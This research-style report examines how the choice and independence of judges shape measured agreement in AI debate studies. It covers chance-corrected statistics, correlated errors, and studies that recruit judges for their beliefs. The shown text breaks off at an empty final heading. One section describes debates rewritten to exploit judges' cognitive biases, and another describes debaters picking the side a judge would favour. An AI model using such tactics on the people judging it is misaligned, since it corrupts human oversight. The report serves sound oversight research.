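# How the choice and independence of judges affect measured agreement in debate studies

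## What agreement between judges measures

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to check directly. The systems take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge then picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Since one side's win is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Debate is meant to let a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone recognise it after seeing each side challenge the other.

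Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it and decides whether to accept that answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) made this comparison with human debaters and consultants, using questions about stories that the judges could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison with AI debaters and consultants, and human judges were right 88% and 78% of the time, respectively.

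The researchers could calculate those percentages because they had an answer key, but debate is meant for questions where nobody has one. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argued that if a source of truth existed, one would train the AI system on it directly, and if none exists there is "no way to measure whether debate produced the correct answer". They proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges do not. That leaves open what to measure when the experimenters don't know the answers either.

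Agreement between judges is the obvious measure to try because it requires no answer key and only a few more judges per debate. If nine out of ten people reach the same verdict after a debate, it is natural to think that the debate made something clear. Irving and Askell suggested comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges as one possible way to identify good judges, though they added that only a source of truth could show whether such a filter works.

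Khan and colleagues screened judges by agreement, without using the answer key. They recruited 30 judges and gave each of them 24 hard questions. They then removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the consensus and everyone who wrote poor explanations, which left 21. When they later checked the key, accuracy and agreement ranked the judges in much the same order. So agreement can track truth, but debate research offers little direct evidence on when it does, because earlier debate experiments relied on a single judge per debate (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*).

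### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of pairs of judges who give the same verdict on the same item. It includes agreement by chance, which is often high. Two people who toss a coin for every verdict agree about half the time. Two people who each pick 93 of 100 questions at random to label "safe", without reading them, agree on about 87.

Cohen's kappa, which applies to two judges, takes this luck out:

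kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement one would expect if each judge kept the same overall rate of each verdict but scattered the verdicts over the items at random. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less than that. Suppose two judges each decide 100 debates about whether a proposal is safe, and disagree on ten of them, five in each direction:

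| 100 debates | Both "safe" | Both "unsafe" | Split | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the proposals look safe | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Nearly all look safe | 88 | 2 | 10 | 90% | 87% | 0.23 |

Raw agreement is 90% in both rows. But in the row where nearly all the proposals look safe, the hard part of the job is spotting the unsafe ones, and both judges flagged only 2 of the 12 proposals that at least one of them flagged.

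Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to larger panels. It averages agreement over all pairs of judges on each item and estimates chance agreement from the whole panel's pooled verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) use alpha to compare agreement within and across social groups of raters. They prefer it because it handles any number of raters, answer options and items, and has Fleiss' kappa as a special case. Alpha can also be calculated when verdicts are missing, which is useful when not every judge sees every debate.

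The gap between raw and corrected agreement can be large. *EJAI* (2026) tested an AI system for questions about environmental justice around data centres. Two people and an AI judge rated whether claims were faithful to their sources, with raw agreement of 89.5% and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25. The choice of correction can also change how AI judges compare with people. By Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, the AI judges agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with one another. By Cohen's kappa, the AI judges did worse, with 0.20 for one of them and 0.34 between the people.

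For many debates, correcting for chance adds little to raw agreement. When each question has its own pair of answers, "answer 1" and "answer 2" are arbitrary labels. If the researcher assigns them at random, the verdicts come out roughly balanced, chance agreement is about 50%, and kappa is about twice the raw agreement minus one. Kappa then ranks studies in the same order as raw agreement. The correction is more useful when a verdict means the same thing on every item, as with "yes" and "no" or "safe" and "unsafe".

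### The same judges in different pools

Agreement depends on the items, the judges and the procedure together, so changing any of them can change the measured agreement, even though people often describe it as a property of the judges or the debate method alone.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), agreement between judges varied with the motion being debated. A jury of AI models judged 60 debates on policy motions with no established right answer and was unanimous in 23 of them. It split in 80% of the debates about shareholding limits for social media companies and in 50% of those about space regulation. It also gave the win to the Opposition in 71.7% of all debates, although the researchers had designed the motions to be even. They could not explain this and left the jury out of their main findings. Judges who all favour the Opposition will agree more often without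 having weighed the arguments any better.

Khan and colleagues generated a fresh transcript for each judge, even when two judges had the same question under the same protocol. Two judges might therefore disagree because they weigh evidence differently or because one read a worse debate. If the same judges had read a shared transcript for each question, agreement would probably have been higher.

The make-up of the pool can matter more than either. Imagine judges who fall into two camps. Any two judges from the same camp agree on 90% of debates, and any two from different camps agree on 30%. If a share s of the pool belongs to one camp, the chance that two judges drawn at random are campmates is s² + (1 − s)², and raw agreement is

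0.9 × [s² + (1 − s)²] + 0.3 × 2s(1 − s)

In an even pool, half of all pairs are campmates, and raw agreement is 60%. In a pool with nine judges from one camp for every one from the other, 82% of pairs are campmates and raw agreement is 79%. Recruit from one camp only and it is 90%. If verdicts are balanced between the two answers, kappa is about 0.20, 0.58 and 0.80 respectively. (These figures assume a large pool. In a panel of ten with five from each camp, every judge has four campmates and five opponents, and raw agreement is about 57%.)

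Someone who reported only the kappa would go from what most researchers call poor reliability to what most call good just by recruiting different judges, even though no judge here has changed their mind. Chance correction adjusts for lopsided verdicts, so it does not correct for a lopsided pool of judges.

The example also limits how accurate these judges can be. If each question has two possible answers, the camps' majority verdicts must match on about a quarter of the questions and differ on the other three quarters to produce these numbers. One camp is wrong whenever they differ, so at least one camp's majority verdict must be wrong on 37.5% of the questions or more. A researcher who recruited only from that camp would still see 90% agreement.

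Whether the 90% figure is inflated depends on the claim it is used to support. In this report, "inflated" means higher than agreement would be in the population and under the procedure that the claim is about. The figure is correct for a claim that members of one camp agree after watching debates. But if the claim is about people in general, and they divide evenly between the camps, the correct figure is 60%, so 90% is inflated by thirty points. Detailed instructions may also raise agreement, but the higher figure is appropriate if every future judge will work under those instructions. Khan and colleagues kept 21 of the 30 judges they recruited, and because low agreement was a reason for removal, those 21 would presumably agree with one another more than the full 30. Their agreement would be inflated as an estimate for ordinary recruits, but not for judges who have passed the same filter.

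### Two meanings of independence

Researchers who report agreement often add that their judges were independent. The word has two meanings, which come apart.

Judges can be independent in two senses. In the first, each judge records a verdict without talking to the others or seeing what they decided. Putting judges in separate rooms or browser windows guarantees this and rules out the effects of conferring. In the second, statistical sense, judges are independent if, given the right answer, one judge's mistake makes another judge's mistake no more likely. No experimenter can guarantee this, because two judges who share a misconception will make the same error even if they have never met.

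*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows that judges can work separately and still make the same errors. Nine AI models from seven developers, with no contact between them, labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when its label differed from the majority label. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

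A standard formula from survey statistics turns this overlap into an effective number of votes. Take n judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of r. The variance of their average vote is larger than it would be for n independent judges by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, which is the same variance that a smaller number of independent judges would give. That smaller number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

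The effective number of judges falls from n when r = 0 to one when r = 1. Nine judges with r = 0.4 count as about two independent judges (9/4.2). Kohli measured r = 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges would not have helped much, because as n grows the effective number approaches 1/r, which is about 2.6 for Kohli's r.

Some of this overlap arises because hard items lead many judges to make errors. Kohli tested for this effect by simulating judges who were independent given both the correct answer and the item's difficulty. Such a panel would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, slightly more than its best single member at 71.8%, and difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall (13.5% with a finer measure of difficulty).

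Human judges appear to do better. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kind of material. That estimate is probably too high, because the answer key was itself a majority vote of human labellers. A misreading shared by most people would therefore be counted as correct rather than as a shared error.

Results are mixed on whether r can be predicted from who the AI judges are. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of 21 judge configurations to check product labels, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. It estimated that the whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still outperformed each of its members. In Kohli's data, models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than models from different developers, and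 the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, expected higher correlation within a family but found the opposite on one of their datasets. A shared background is a reason to suspect shared errors, but the size of the overlap has to be measured.

A panel of judges can have a lower effective number than another panel and still be more accurate. Hossain and colleagues compared three of the strongest AI models, from three different companies, with five smaller open-weight ones (models whose parameters anyone can download). The strong models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 votes, while the five small models counted as 2.8. But the majority of the strong models was right on 93.3% of items, compared with 70.5% for the majority of the small ones.

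Judges can make overlapping errors even when their agreement is low. The main panel in Hossain and colleagues' study, ten judges built from five small models, had poor agreement, with a kappa and an alpha of 0.20. Yet their errors overlapped enough that the ten votes were equivalent to only 3.5 independent votes. This overlap also affects significance tests. In 28% of the samples from one category of questions, a test that treated every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference, while a test that counted each question once found none.

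All of this requires an answer key, because we can't identify a judge's errors without knowing the correct answers. For debates with no known answer, researchers can only estimate r on questions that do have known answers and hope that the estimate still applies.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

The classic argument for trusting a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each judge is right more often than not, and the judges' errors are independent given the truth. Then the majority is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy rises towards 100% as the panel grows. With nine judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time.

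If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic gives a correct majority 27% of the time, and adding judges lowers that percentage further. Irving and Askell noted, in discussing teams of judges, that majority votes can turn weakly good judgments into strong ones or make weakly bad judgments worse.

Agreement between judges does not show how accurate they are. If two judges each answer a two-option question correctly with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 82% for both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, so a researcher who observes 82% agreement needs some other reason to think that the judges are very good rather than very bad. If the judges' errors are correlated, the agreement rate does not even narrow their accuracy to these two values, because judges who all apply the same rule always agree, however accurate the rule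 is.

Agreement between judges still gives some information about accuracy. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right on 90.9% of items, against 63.1% when at least one dissented. But their unanimity was much weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges. Nine independent judges of that quality would be wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items, while these models were wrong on 9.1%. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) used statistical methods to estimate accuracy from the agreement of AI judges who were rating replies in debates, but the estimates did not reliably match the official scores. The gap was widest for Quality, the criterion for truthfulness in the judges' rating scheme, which was based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation.

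The assumption that judges err independently is especially doubtful in debate. A misleading argument in a transcript can cause the same mistake in every judge who reads it. Debaters also learn to win by convincing the judge. Irving and Askell expected debate to help strong judges see past their biases but to make weak judges' biases worse. If judges share a weakness, a well-trained debater has an incentive to exploit it, and the resulting verdicts will be wrong and nearly unanimous.

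This also suggests why the filter in Khan and colleagues' study worked as well as it did. Their judges were 88% accurate in the main experiments, and when most judges are right, the people who disagree with the consensus are mostly the ones making mistakes. On questions where the false side persuades most judges, the same filter would remove the people who answered correctly.

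## AI debates judged by people chosen for their prior beliefs

Most judges can be wrong together because they held the same wrong belief before the debate began. According to Quanta Magazine, Irving, Christiano and Amodei cautioned in 2018 that people tend to believe what they want to hear, and that this could outweigh the benefit of debate. Many later experiments avoided the problem by asking about stories the judges had never read and so had no firm opinions about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead recruited people for their existing opinions.

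The judges were English speakers in the United States, selected so that some held mainstream beliefs and others sceptical ones. For COVID-19, the researchers recorded each judge's views on the origin of the virus and the effectiveness of vaccines and masks. They also recorded age, gender, education, politics and whether the judge lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside. Each judge then assessed several factual claims about COVID-19 or climate change, after hearing from either two opposed AI advisers (debate) or a single one (consultancy). OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the advisers. The claims were controversial among the public but had known answers, so the researchers could score every verdict.

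Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy on both COVID-19 and climate claims. The first version of the paper reported an overall accuracy gain of 10%, and the published version gives a range of 4 to 10% across the two topics. The COVID-19 gain works out to about 10 percentage points, so the 4% is presumably for climate.

### What a study of one group would have found

The COVID-19 figure is an average across two groups of judges with quite different results. Compared with consultancy, debate raised accuracy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptical judges.

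The accuracies behind these gains can be estimated from other figures in the paper. Human judges overall were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. The odds of a correct verdict (the number of right verdicts for each wrong one) were 1.10 times as high for mainstream judges as for sceptics. If the groups were the same size, mainstream judges were right about 71% of the time and sceptics about 69%. Subtracting the gains gives accuracies after consultancy of 56% for mainstream judges and 64% for sceptics. These imply an odds ratio of 0.70, the same as Rahman and colleagues report for consultancy, so the estimates are probably close.

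Sceptics did better than mainstream judges with a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate particularly helps people with mainstream views because it exposes them to competing evidence and counterarguments. Alternatively, sceptics may be warier of a lone confident adviser, which is useful when the adviser is wrong. The debates seem to have been much the same for both groups. AI raters found that debaters relied on conflicting evidence for 67% of the claims put to each group, and the rates for the other common strategies were also similar between the groups.

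Now suppose the researchers had recruited only one of the groups. The published interval for the difference between the groups allows a rough estimate of what each half of the study would have shown on its own, if both halves contributed equally to the uncertainty:

| COVID-19 claims (reconstructed) | Right after consultancy | Right after debate | Effect of debate on the odds of a correct verdict | Approximate 95% interval |
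|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges only | 56% | 71% | 1.9 times | 1.3 to 2.9 |
| Sceptical judges only | 64% | 69% | 1.2 times | 0.8 to 1.9 |

The choice of judges would have changed the conclusion, even with the same debate method and the same kind of claims. With only mainstream judges, a study would have found that debate nearly doubles the odds of a correct verdict, and that judges with a single adviser (consultancy) do little better than chance. With only sceptics, it would have found that consultancy works reasonably well and that debate makes no clear difference.

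The full study doesn't establish that debate helps the two groups differently, either. Rahman and colleagues estimate that the effect of debate on the odds was 1.55 times as large for mainstream judges as for sceptics, but the 95% interval runs from 0.87 to 2.74 (p = 0.13). Debate may therefore help both groups equally, and the gap between 15.2 and 4.7 may be mostly noise. There is still good reason to recruit both groups, because a study of only one group could not test for a difference.

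If the gap is real, the overall gain depends on the mix of judges. A pool with equal numbers from each group gives the 10-point gain. A pool that is 80% mainstream would give a gain of about 13 points, and a pool that is 80% sceptical would give about 7.

### How much these judges would have agreed

The agreement rates that Rahman and colleagues discuss are between people and AI judges. For agreement between people one has to start from the accuracies and make assumptions. The simplest are that each claim has two possible verdicts, that everyone in a group is equally accurate, and that judges' errors are independent given the right answer. The reconstructed accuracies then give these rates:

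| Implied agreement (arithmetic) | Two mainstream judges | Two sceptics | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51% | 54% | 52% |
| Debate | 59% | 57% | 58% |

Debate raises agreement in every column simply because it makes judges right more often. The three figures in each row are nearly equal, so recruiting judges from one group or both seems to make no difference to agreement.

That conclusion comes entirely from the independence assumption. People with the same beliefs about vaccines and masks presumably tend to get the same claims wrong, but we can't tell from accuracy figures whether they do. Suppose each group is unanimous on every claim, and after a debate mainstream judges are right on 71% of the claims and sceptics on 69%. At one extreme, the groups never make the same mistake, so they disagree on 60% of the claims and agree on 40%. At the other, sceptics are wrong on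 every claim that mainstream judges get wrong and on another 2% of the claims, so the groups agree on 98%.

Rahman and colleagues find "virtually identical accuracy" in the two groups of judges after debate. This does not show that the groups agreed, because they may have judged different claims correctly. To learn whether debate brings opposed judges together, a researcher has to compare their verdicts claim by claim.

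For two judges from the same group, 59% and 57% are close to the lowest agreement possible at these accuracies. If a large group is right 71% of the time on average, its members agree least when every claim is equally hard. If nearly everyone misjudges some claims and nobody misjudges the rest, agreement is higher at the same average accuracy.

The comparison with AI judges suggests that claims do differ in this way. Rahman and colleagues had an AI judge assess each claim that a person had judged, under the same protocol. After debates, an AI judge that was not told whom to imitate gave the same verdict as the person 67.9% of the time. As a judge, GPT-4o was right on 69.8% of claims, about the same as the people. If its errors had been independent of theirs, it would have agreed with them only about 58% of the time. The extra ten points correspond to an error correlation of about 0.24, so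 the AI judge tended to err on the same claims as people. If two people's errors overlapped to the same degree, they would agree on about 68% of claims, and every figure in the second row of the table above would be ten points too low.

Rahman and colleagues also tried to imitate their human judges by giving AI judges personas, each with the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of a real participant. These judges were more accurate than the people, at 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. But in debates, a persona judge agreed with the person it was modelled on 66.1% of the time, slightly less than the 67.9% for the judge without a persona. For sceptics, adding the persona lowered agreement from 70.4% to 64.8%. Personas did help in consultancy, where agreement rose from 52.2% to 64.7%. At least for debates, this evidence is discouraging for researchers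 who can't find enough sceptics and are considering simulating them.

### Who judged in other AI debate studies

Other researchers have mostly chosen judges for competence and care. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judges could question the debaters for as long as they liked, with a penalty for each turn. They had to be unfamiliar with the story, and anyone who had already seen a debate about it would have learned some of the facts. Each person could therefore judge only one debate per story, so having several people judge the same debate would leave fewer judges for other debates about that story. This may be one reason why single judges became usual.

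Khan and colleagues recruited judges through the data-labelling firm Pareto and kept 21 after applying their agreement filter. These judges assessed debates about science fiction stories they had not read. The study optimised its debaters to persuade a particular judge model, but the gain from more persuasive debaters also appeared with judges whose preferences were not used in the optimisation, which is some evidence that the result was not specific to one judge. People were also better calibrated after debates than after consultancies, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right.

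Khan and colleagues also found that combining several people's votes raised accuracy to as much as 98% in static debates, whose transcripts judges read without taking part, compared with 88% for individual judges in the main experiments. Voting can only help that much if people tend to be wrong about different questions. Combining the votes of the nine AI models in Kohli's study barely improved accuracy. Two features of Khan and colleagues' design would have helped make the human judges' errors more independent. Judges had no reason to hold prior beliefs about stories they hadn't read, and each judge read a different transcript, so a single misleading argument could not mislead them all. Neither condition is guaranteed when a panel reads one transcript about a public controversy.

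Recruitment platforms also affect who takes part in a study. Many researchers recruit participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, ran the same survey in 2024 on a Prolific sample and a nationally representative one. The Prolific sample closely matched the census for age and sex, and roughly matched it for race, ethnicity and region. But its members were better educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI. They also expressed less moral concern for AI and saw lower risks from it.

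This matters most for debates about AI policy, where judges from such a pool would start with a shared lean that the usual demographic table does not show. It may also matter for other subjects. Scepticism about COVID-19 vaccines, for example, is probably less common among educated liberals. If so, a researcher who uses Prolific without asking about beliefs will recruit mostly judges with mainstream views. On the figures above, the measured benefit of debate would then be closer to 15 points than to 5.

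### A weakness that people share without sharing beliefs

Choosing judges with different beliefs would not remove errors that come from how people in general respond to arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested for such errors with detective stories. In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Judges had not read the story and had to work out from the debate who was guilty.

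The researchers wrote one ordinary debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit one of four known biases, leaving the other side's words unchanged:

- anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one hears first
- verbosity, the tendency to take length for quality
- fallacy oversight, the tendency to miss errors in logic
- pro-jargon bias, the tendency to trust technical language even when it adds nothing

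Each technique was applied to each side in two variants, making 68 debates including the four ordinary ones. Each technique therefore helped the correct side in half of the rewritten debates and hurt it in the other half.

Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people on Prolific who were fluent in English and had a 100% approval rate from earlier studies. They paid each person $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus 50 cents for naming the real culprit. Participants passed a comprehension check, did a practice round with feedback and then judged one debate each, reading it turn by turn at a minimum pace. The researchers planned to have five people judge each rewritten debate and twenty judge each ordinary one, which is unusually many for this field.

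Afterwards the researchers excluded 31 people who had failed a check on the story or read faster than 400 words a minute, leaving 369. Such exclusions raise agreement slightly. If the 31 had been guessing and any two of the others agreed 60% of the time, keeping everyone would have lowered agreement to about 58.5%. Excluding them is sensible if the claim is about attentive readers.

The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. This figure is half the difference between manipulating one side and manipulating the other, so switching the manipulated side changed a suspect's share of the guilty verdicts by about 17 points. The separate estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant on its own, so the study doesn't show which techniques work.

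There are two reasons to be careful with the 8.6 figure. The main test treats the 369 verdicts as independent observations, but groups of about five people read the same dialogue and all the dialogues came from four stories, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. Liu and colleagues also tried each dialogue on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The figure is therefore an estimate for rhetoric that had already worked on at least one AI judge. But debaters trained to win would go through a similar selection, so this may be the more relevant estimate for AI safety.

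A shift like this makes separate judges err together, but the overlap can be small. Suppose judges are normally right 70% of the time, and manipulation moves this to 61.4% in half of the debates and 78.6% in the other half. The correlation between their errors would be only about 0.035. By the formula for effective votes, nine such judges would be equivalent to seven independent ones, and a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 28. Kohli's models had a much higher error correlation of 0.39.

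How a manipulation affects agreement depends on which way the judges already leaned. At 70% accuracy, two judges with no other source of shared error agree 58% of the time. Agreement rises to 66% if the manipulation favours the true culprit, but falls to 53% if it favours the innocent suspect, because it then works against the majority and divides the judges more evenly. A manipulation would have to be much stronger to produce 66% agreement with most judges choosing the innocent suspect, lowering accuracy from 70% to about 21%.

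### Questions without a known answer

All of these studies used questions with answer keys. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, held debates on subjective ones, where agreement between judges would have been most useful as a measure. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They kept the 145 on which four AI models each gave a consistent answer when the wording changed. The judge in every debate was a single AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and no people judged. (The same group used human judges in its 2026 study, some of whom deliberated.)

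The design shows that a judge's beliefs can affect a debate before the judge reads any of it. Before a debate, Rahman and colleagues told a model about the judge it would face, describing a person whose outlook conflicted with the model's own views, and let it choose a side. The models tended to choose the side that the judge would like. The actual judge had no persona and was instructed to be objective. Debaters who know that a pool of human judges leans one way might similarly adapt their arguments, which could push the verdicts further in that direction and raise agreement. The researchers avoided this with their human judges by not telling the debaters what those judges believed.

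Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared the arguments in pairs, it rated those that went against the debater's own beliefs as higher in quality. A different model had judged persuasiveness, so it isn't clear whether the results differ because the two models rate arguments differently or because more persuasive arguments can be lower in quality. Having both models judge both persuasiveness and quality would have helped to separate these explanations.

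Claude 3.5 Haiku also significantly favoured the second speaker in sequential debates, where that speaker can answer the first and has the last word. In simultaneous debates, neither side sees the other's argument for the current round before writing its own. Only one judge model was used, so it is unclear whether other models or people would show the same preference. If they would, switching a study from simultaneous to sequential debates could raise agreement between judges by leading them all to favour the second speaker.

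## Rating studies that compare agreement within and across social groups

To test whether people with a shared background agree more with one another than with outsiders, a researcher needs many people from known groups to judge the same items. Debate experiments with one judge per debate can't provide such data, but studies of chatbot safety and offensive language can, because researchers in those fields often collect dozens of ratings of each item and record the raters' age, gender, ethnicity or country.

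### How GRASP tests a grouping

Prabhakaran and colleagues built GRASP to test whether a given way of grouping raters matters for a given task. One of their datasets, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. All 104 raters, who lived in the United States, checked every conversation for 16 kinds of safety problem. If a rater found any, that rater's verdict was "unsafe".

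Twelve of the raters were Latine women (women of Latin American background). For them the method works as follows:

1. Pair each of the twelve with each of the others, which gives 66 pairs, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha. This is the within-group agreement, 0.238.
2. Pair each of the twelve with each of the 92 other raters, which gives 1,104 pairs, and calculate the equivalent statistic. This is the cross-group agreement, 0.199.
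3. Divide one by the other. The result, 0.238/0.199 = 1.196, is the group association index. Above 1, members agree with one another more than with outsiders, and below 1 they agree with outsiders more.
4. Shuffle the demographic profiles among the 104 raters, leaving each person's 350 verdicts together, so that the "Latine women" are now twelve arbitrary people. Recalculate the index, repeat many times, and count how often it comes out higher than 1.196. Here it did so in fewer than 5% of shuffles.

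The last step is a permutation test that shuffles whole raters. Each rater supplied 350 verdicts, and an ordinary significance test would wrongly treat them as independent observations.

| Raters in DICES-350 | Number | Within-group | Cross-group | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.071 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.916 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
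| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

Neither age nor gender had a significant index on its own, but gender mattered in combination with ethnicity. White men were unusually cohesive, while white women were unusually divided. Asian women agreed with outsiders almost twice as much as with one another, so recruiting only Asian women to make the pool more uniform would have lowered agreement.

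These differences are all modest. In DICES-350, recruiting only from the most cohesive group would raise alpha from about 0.17 to 0.238, whereas in the invented example of two camps of judges, recruiting from one camp instead of both raised kappa from 0.20 to 0.80.

Raw agreement could change more than alpha. Raters overall chose "safe" about twice as often as "unsafe", and white men chose it nearly three times as often. If we ignore the few "unsure" verdicts, those rates and the alphas imply that two raters from the whole pool agreed about 63% of the time and two white men about 71%. Much of that gap comes from the white men's stronger tendency to choose "safe".

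The evidence for some of the groups is also weaker than it looks. The test counts only the shuffles on the side where the real value fell, so a group with no real pattern has about a 10% chance of a p-value below 0.05. Testing ten simple groups and ten combinations of ethnicity and gender would therefore produce about two false positives on average. Prabhakaran and colleagues found six significant indices, and only the one for white men remained significant after they corrected for multiple testing.

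In their other dataset, D3, about 4,300 people from eight world regions rated social media posts for offensiveness, with about 24 ratings per post. Six of the eight regions had an index significantly above 1, and so did raters aged 18 to 30. Age therefore mattered for offensiveness, but no age effect was detected for chatbot safety. The highest index, 2.225, belonged to raters over 50 from China and culturally related countries, but their within-group alpha was only 0.137. The index was high because their agreement with everyone else was only 0.061, and dividing by such a small number can make a minor difference look large.

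### Raters in India and the United States

For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) recruited 96 people in India and the United States to judge 990 chatbot conversations, with 40 people answering 24 safety questions about each. The average distance between two raters' answers, where a lower number means more agreement, was 0.0297 for two US raters and 0.0644 for two Indian raters. If this distance is the share of entries that differ when answers are coded as zeros and ones, two US raters disagreed on about one of the 24 questions on average, and two Indian raters on a little over two.

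A study with only US raters would therefore have reported higher agreement than a study with both groups. But the measure does not correct for chance agreement. If US raters flagged fewer problems, their ratings would be closer together even if they disagreed about which conversations were unsafe.

Where the raters came from within each country may have mattered as much. Aroyo and colleagues used two recruitment pools, and in both countries raters from Pool 1 were closer together:

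| Average distance between raters | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.0183 | 0.0433 |
| India | 0.0454 | 0.0817 |

US raters from Pool 2 disagreed with one another about as much as Indian raters from Pool 1 did. The overall difference between the pools was not statistically significant, and Pool 2 had only 24 people. Pool 1 supplied about three quarters of the raters in each country, so the mix of pools does not explain the gap between the countries.

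Two other findings apply to panels of any make-up. On about a quarter of the conversations, the 40 raters split almost evenly, with 15 to 25 votes on either side. When opinion is evenly divided, a panel of three will still be unanimous a quarter of the time, so a small panel can easily hide a real split. Also, of the 19 people who took part twice, four months apart, 11 contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Some disagreement between raters therefore comes from individual inconsistency, which choosing different groups won't remove.

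### Why the experts agreed

People may also agree because they share training or a rulebook. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) analysed two groups' safety ratings of AI-generated images. Five experts followed detailed guidelines to label each image and its prompt safe or unsafe. A demographically balanced crowd rated the same material from 0 to 4 according to their own perceptions.

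On average, 4.09 of the five experts gave an image the same rating. This means that two experts picked at random agreed on between 64% and 73% of the images, depending on how often the panel was unanimous. Reading the average as 80% agreement would be misleading because, with two options, at least three of the five experts always give the same rating, and an average of 3.44 out of five coin tosses would land the same way.

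Among the crowd raters, alpha within each ethnic group was between 0.23 and 0.27, and agreement with raters outside the group was nearly the same. The group association indices ranged from 0.98 to 1.12. Only the highest, for Black raters, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

Comparing the experts with the crowd can't establish that expertise produces agreement or that diversity reduces it, because the two groups differed in at least three ways. The experts had expertise, they had guidelines, and they chose between two options rather than five. They may also have had similar backgrounds. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which introduced the dataset, reports that nobody collected demographic information about the experts, so their knowledge can't be separated from their cultural or lived experience.

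The design allows comparisons between demographic groups within the crowd, where everyone used the same scale without the experts' guidelines, but it cannot show why the experts agreed. Testing that would require some experts to rate without the guidelines and some crowd members to rate with them, all on one scale and with everyone's background recorded. Mishra and colleagues describe the experts' judgments as a shared understanding prescribed by the guidelines, but their model assumes this and they did not test it.

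They also found that which raters look unreliable depends on whose labels they are compared with. They checked whether others were more likely to call an image unsafe when a group scored it higher. Latinx and East Asian groups did worst when compared with the experts, while Black groups did worst when compared with the rest of the crowd. A filter like Khan and colleagues' could therefore remove different people depending on whose consensus it used. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups.

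### How much demographic traits explain

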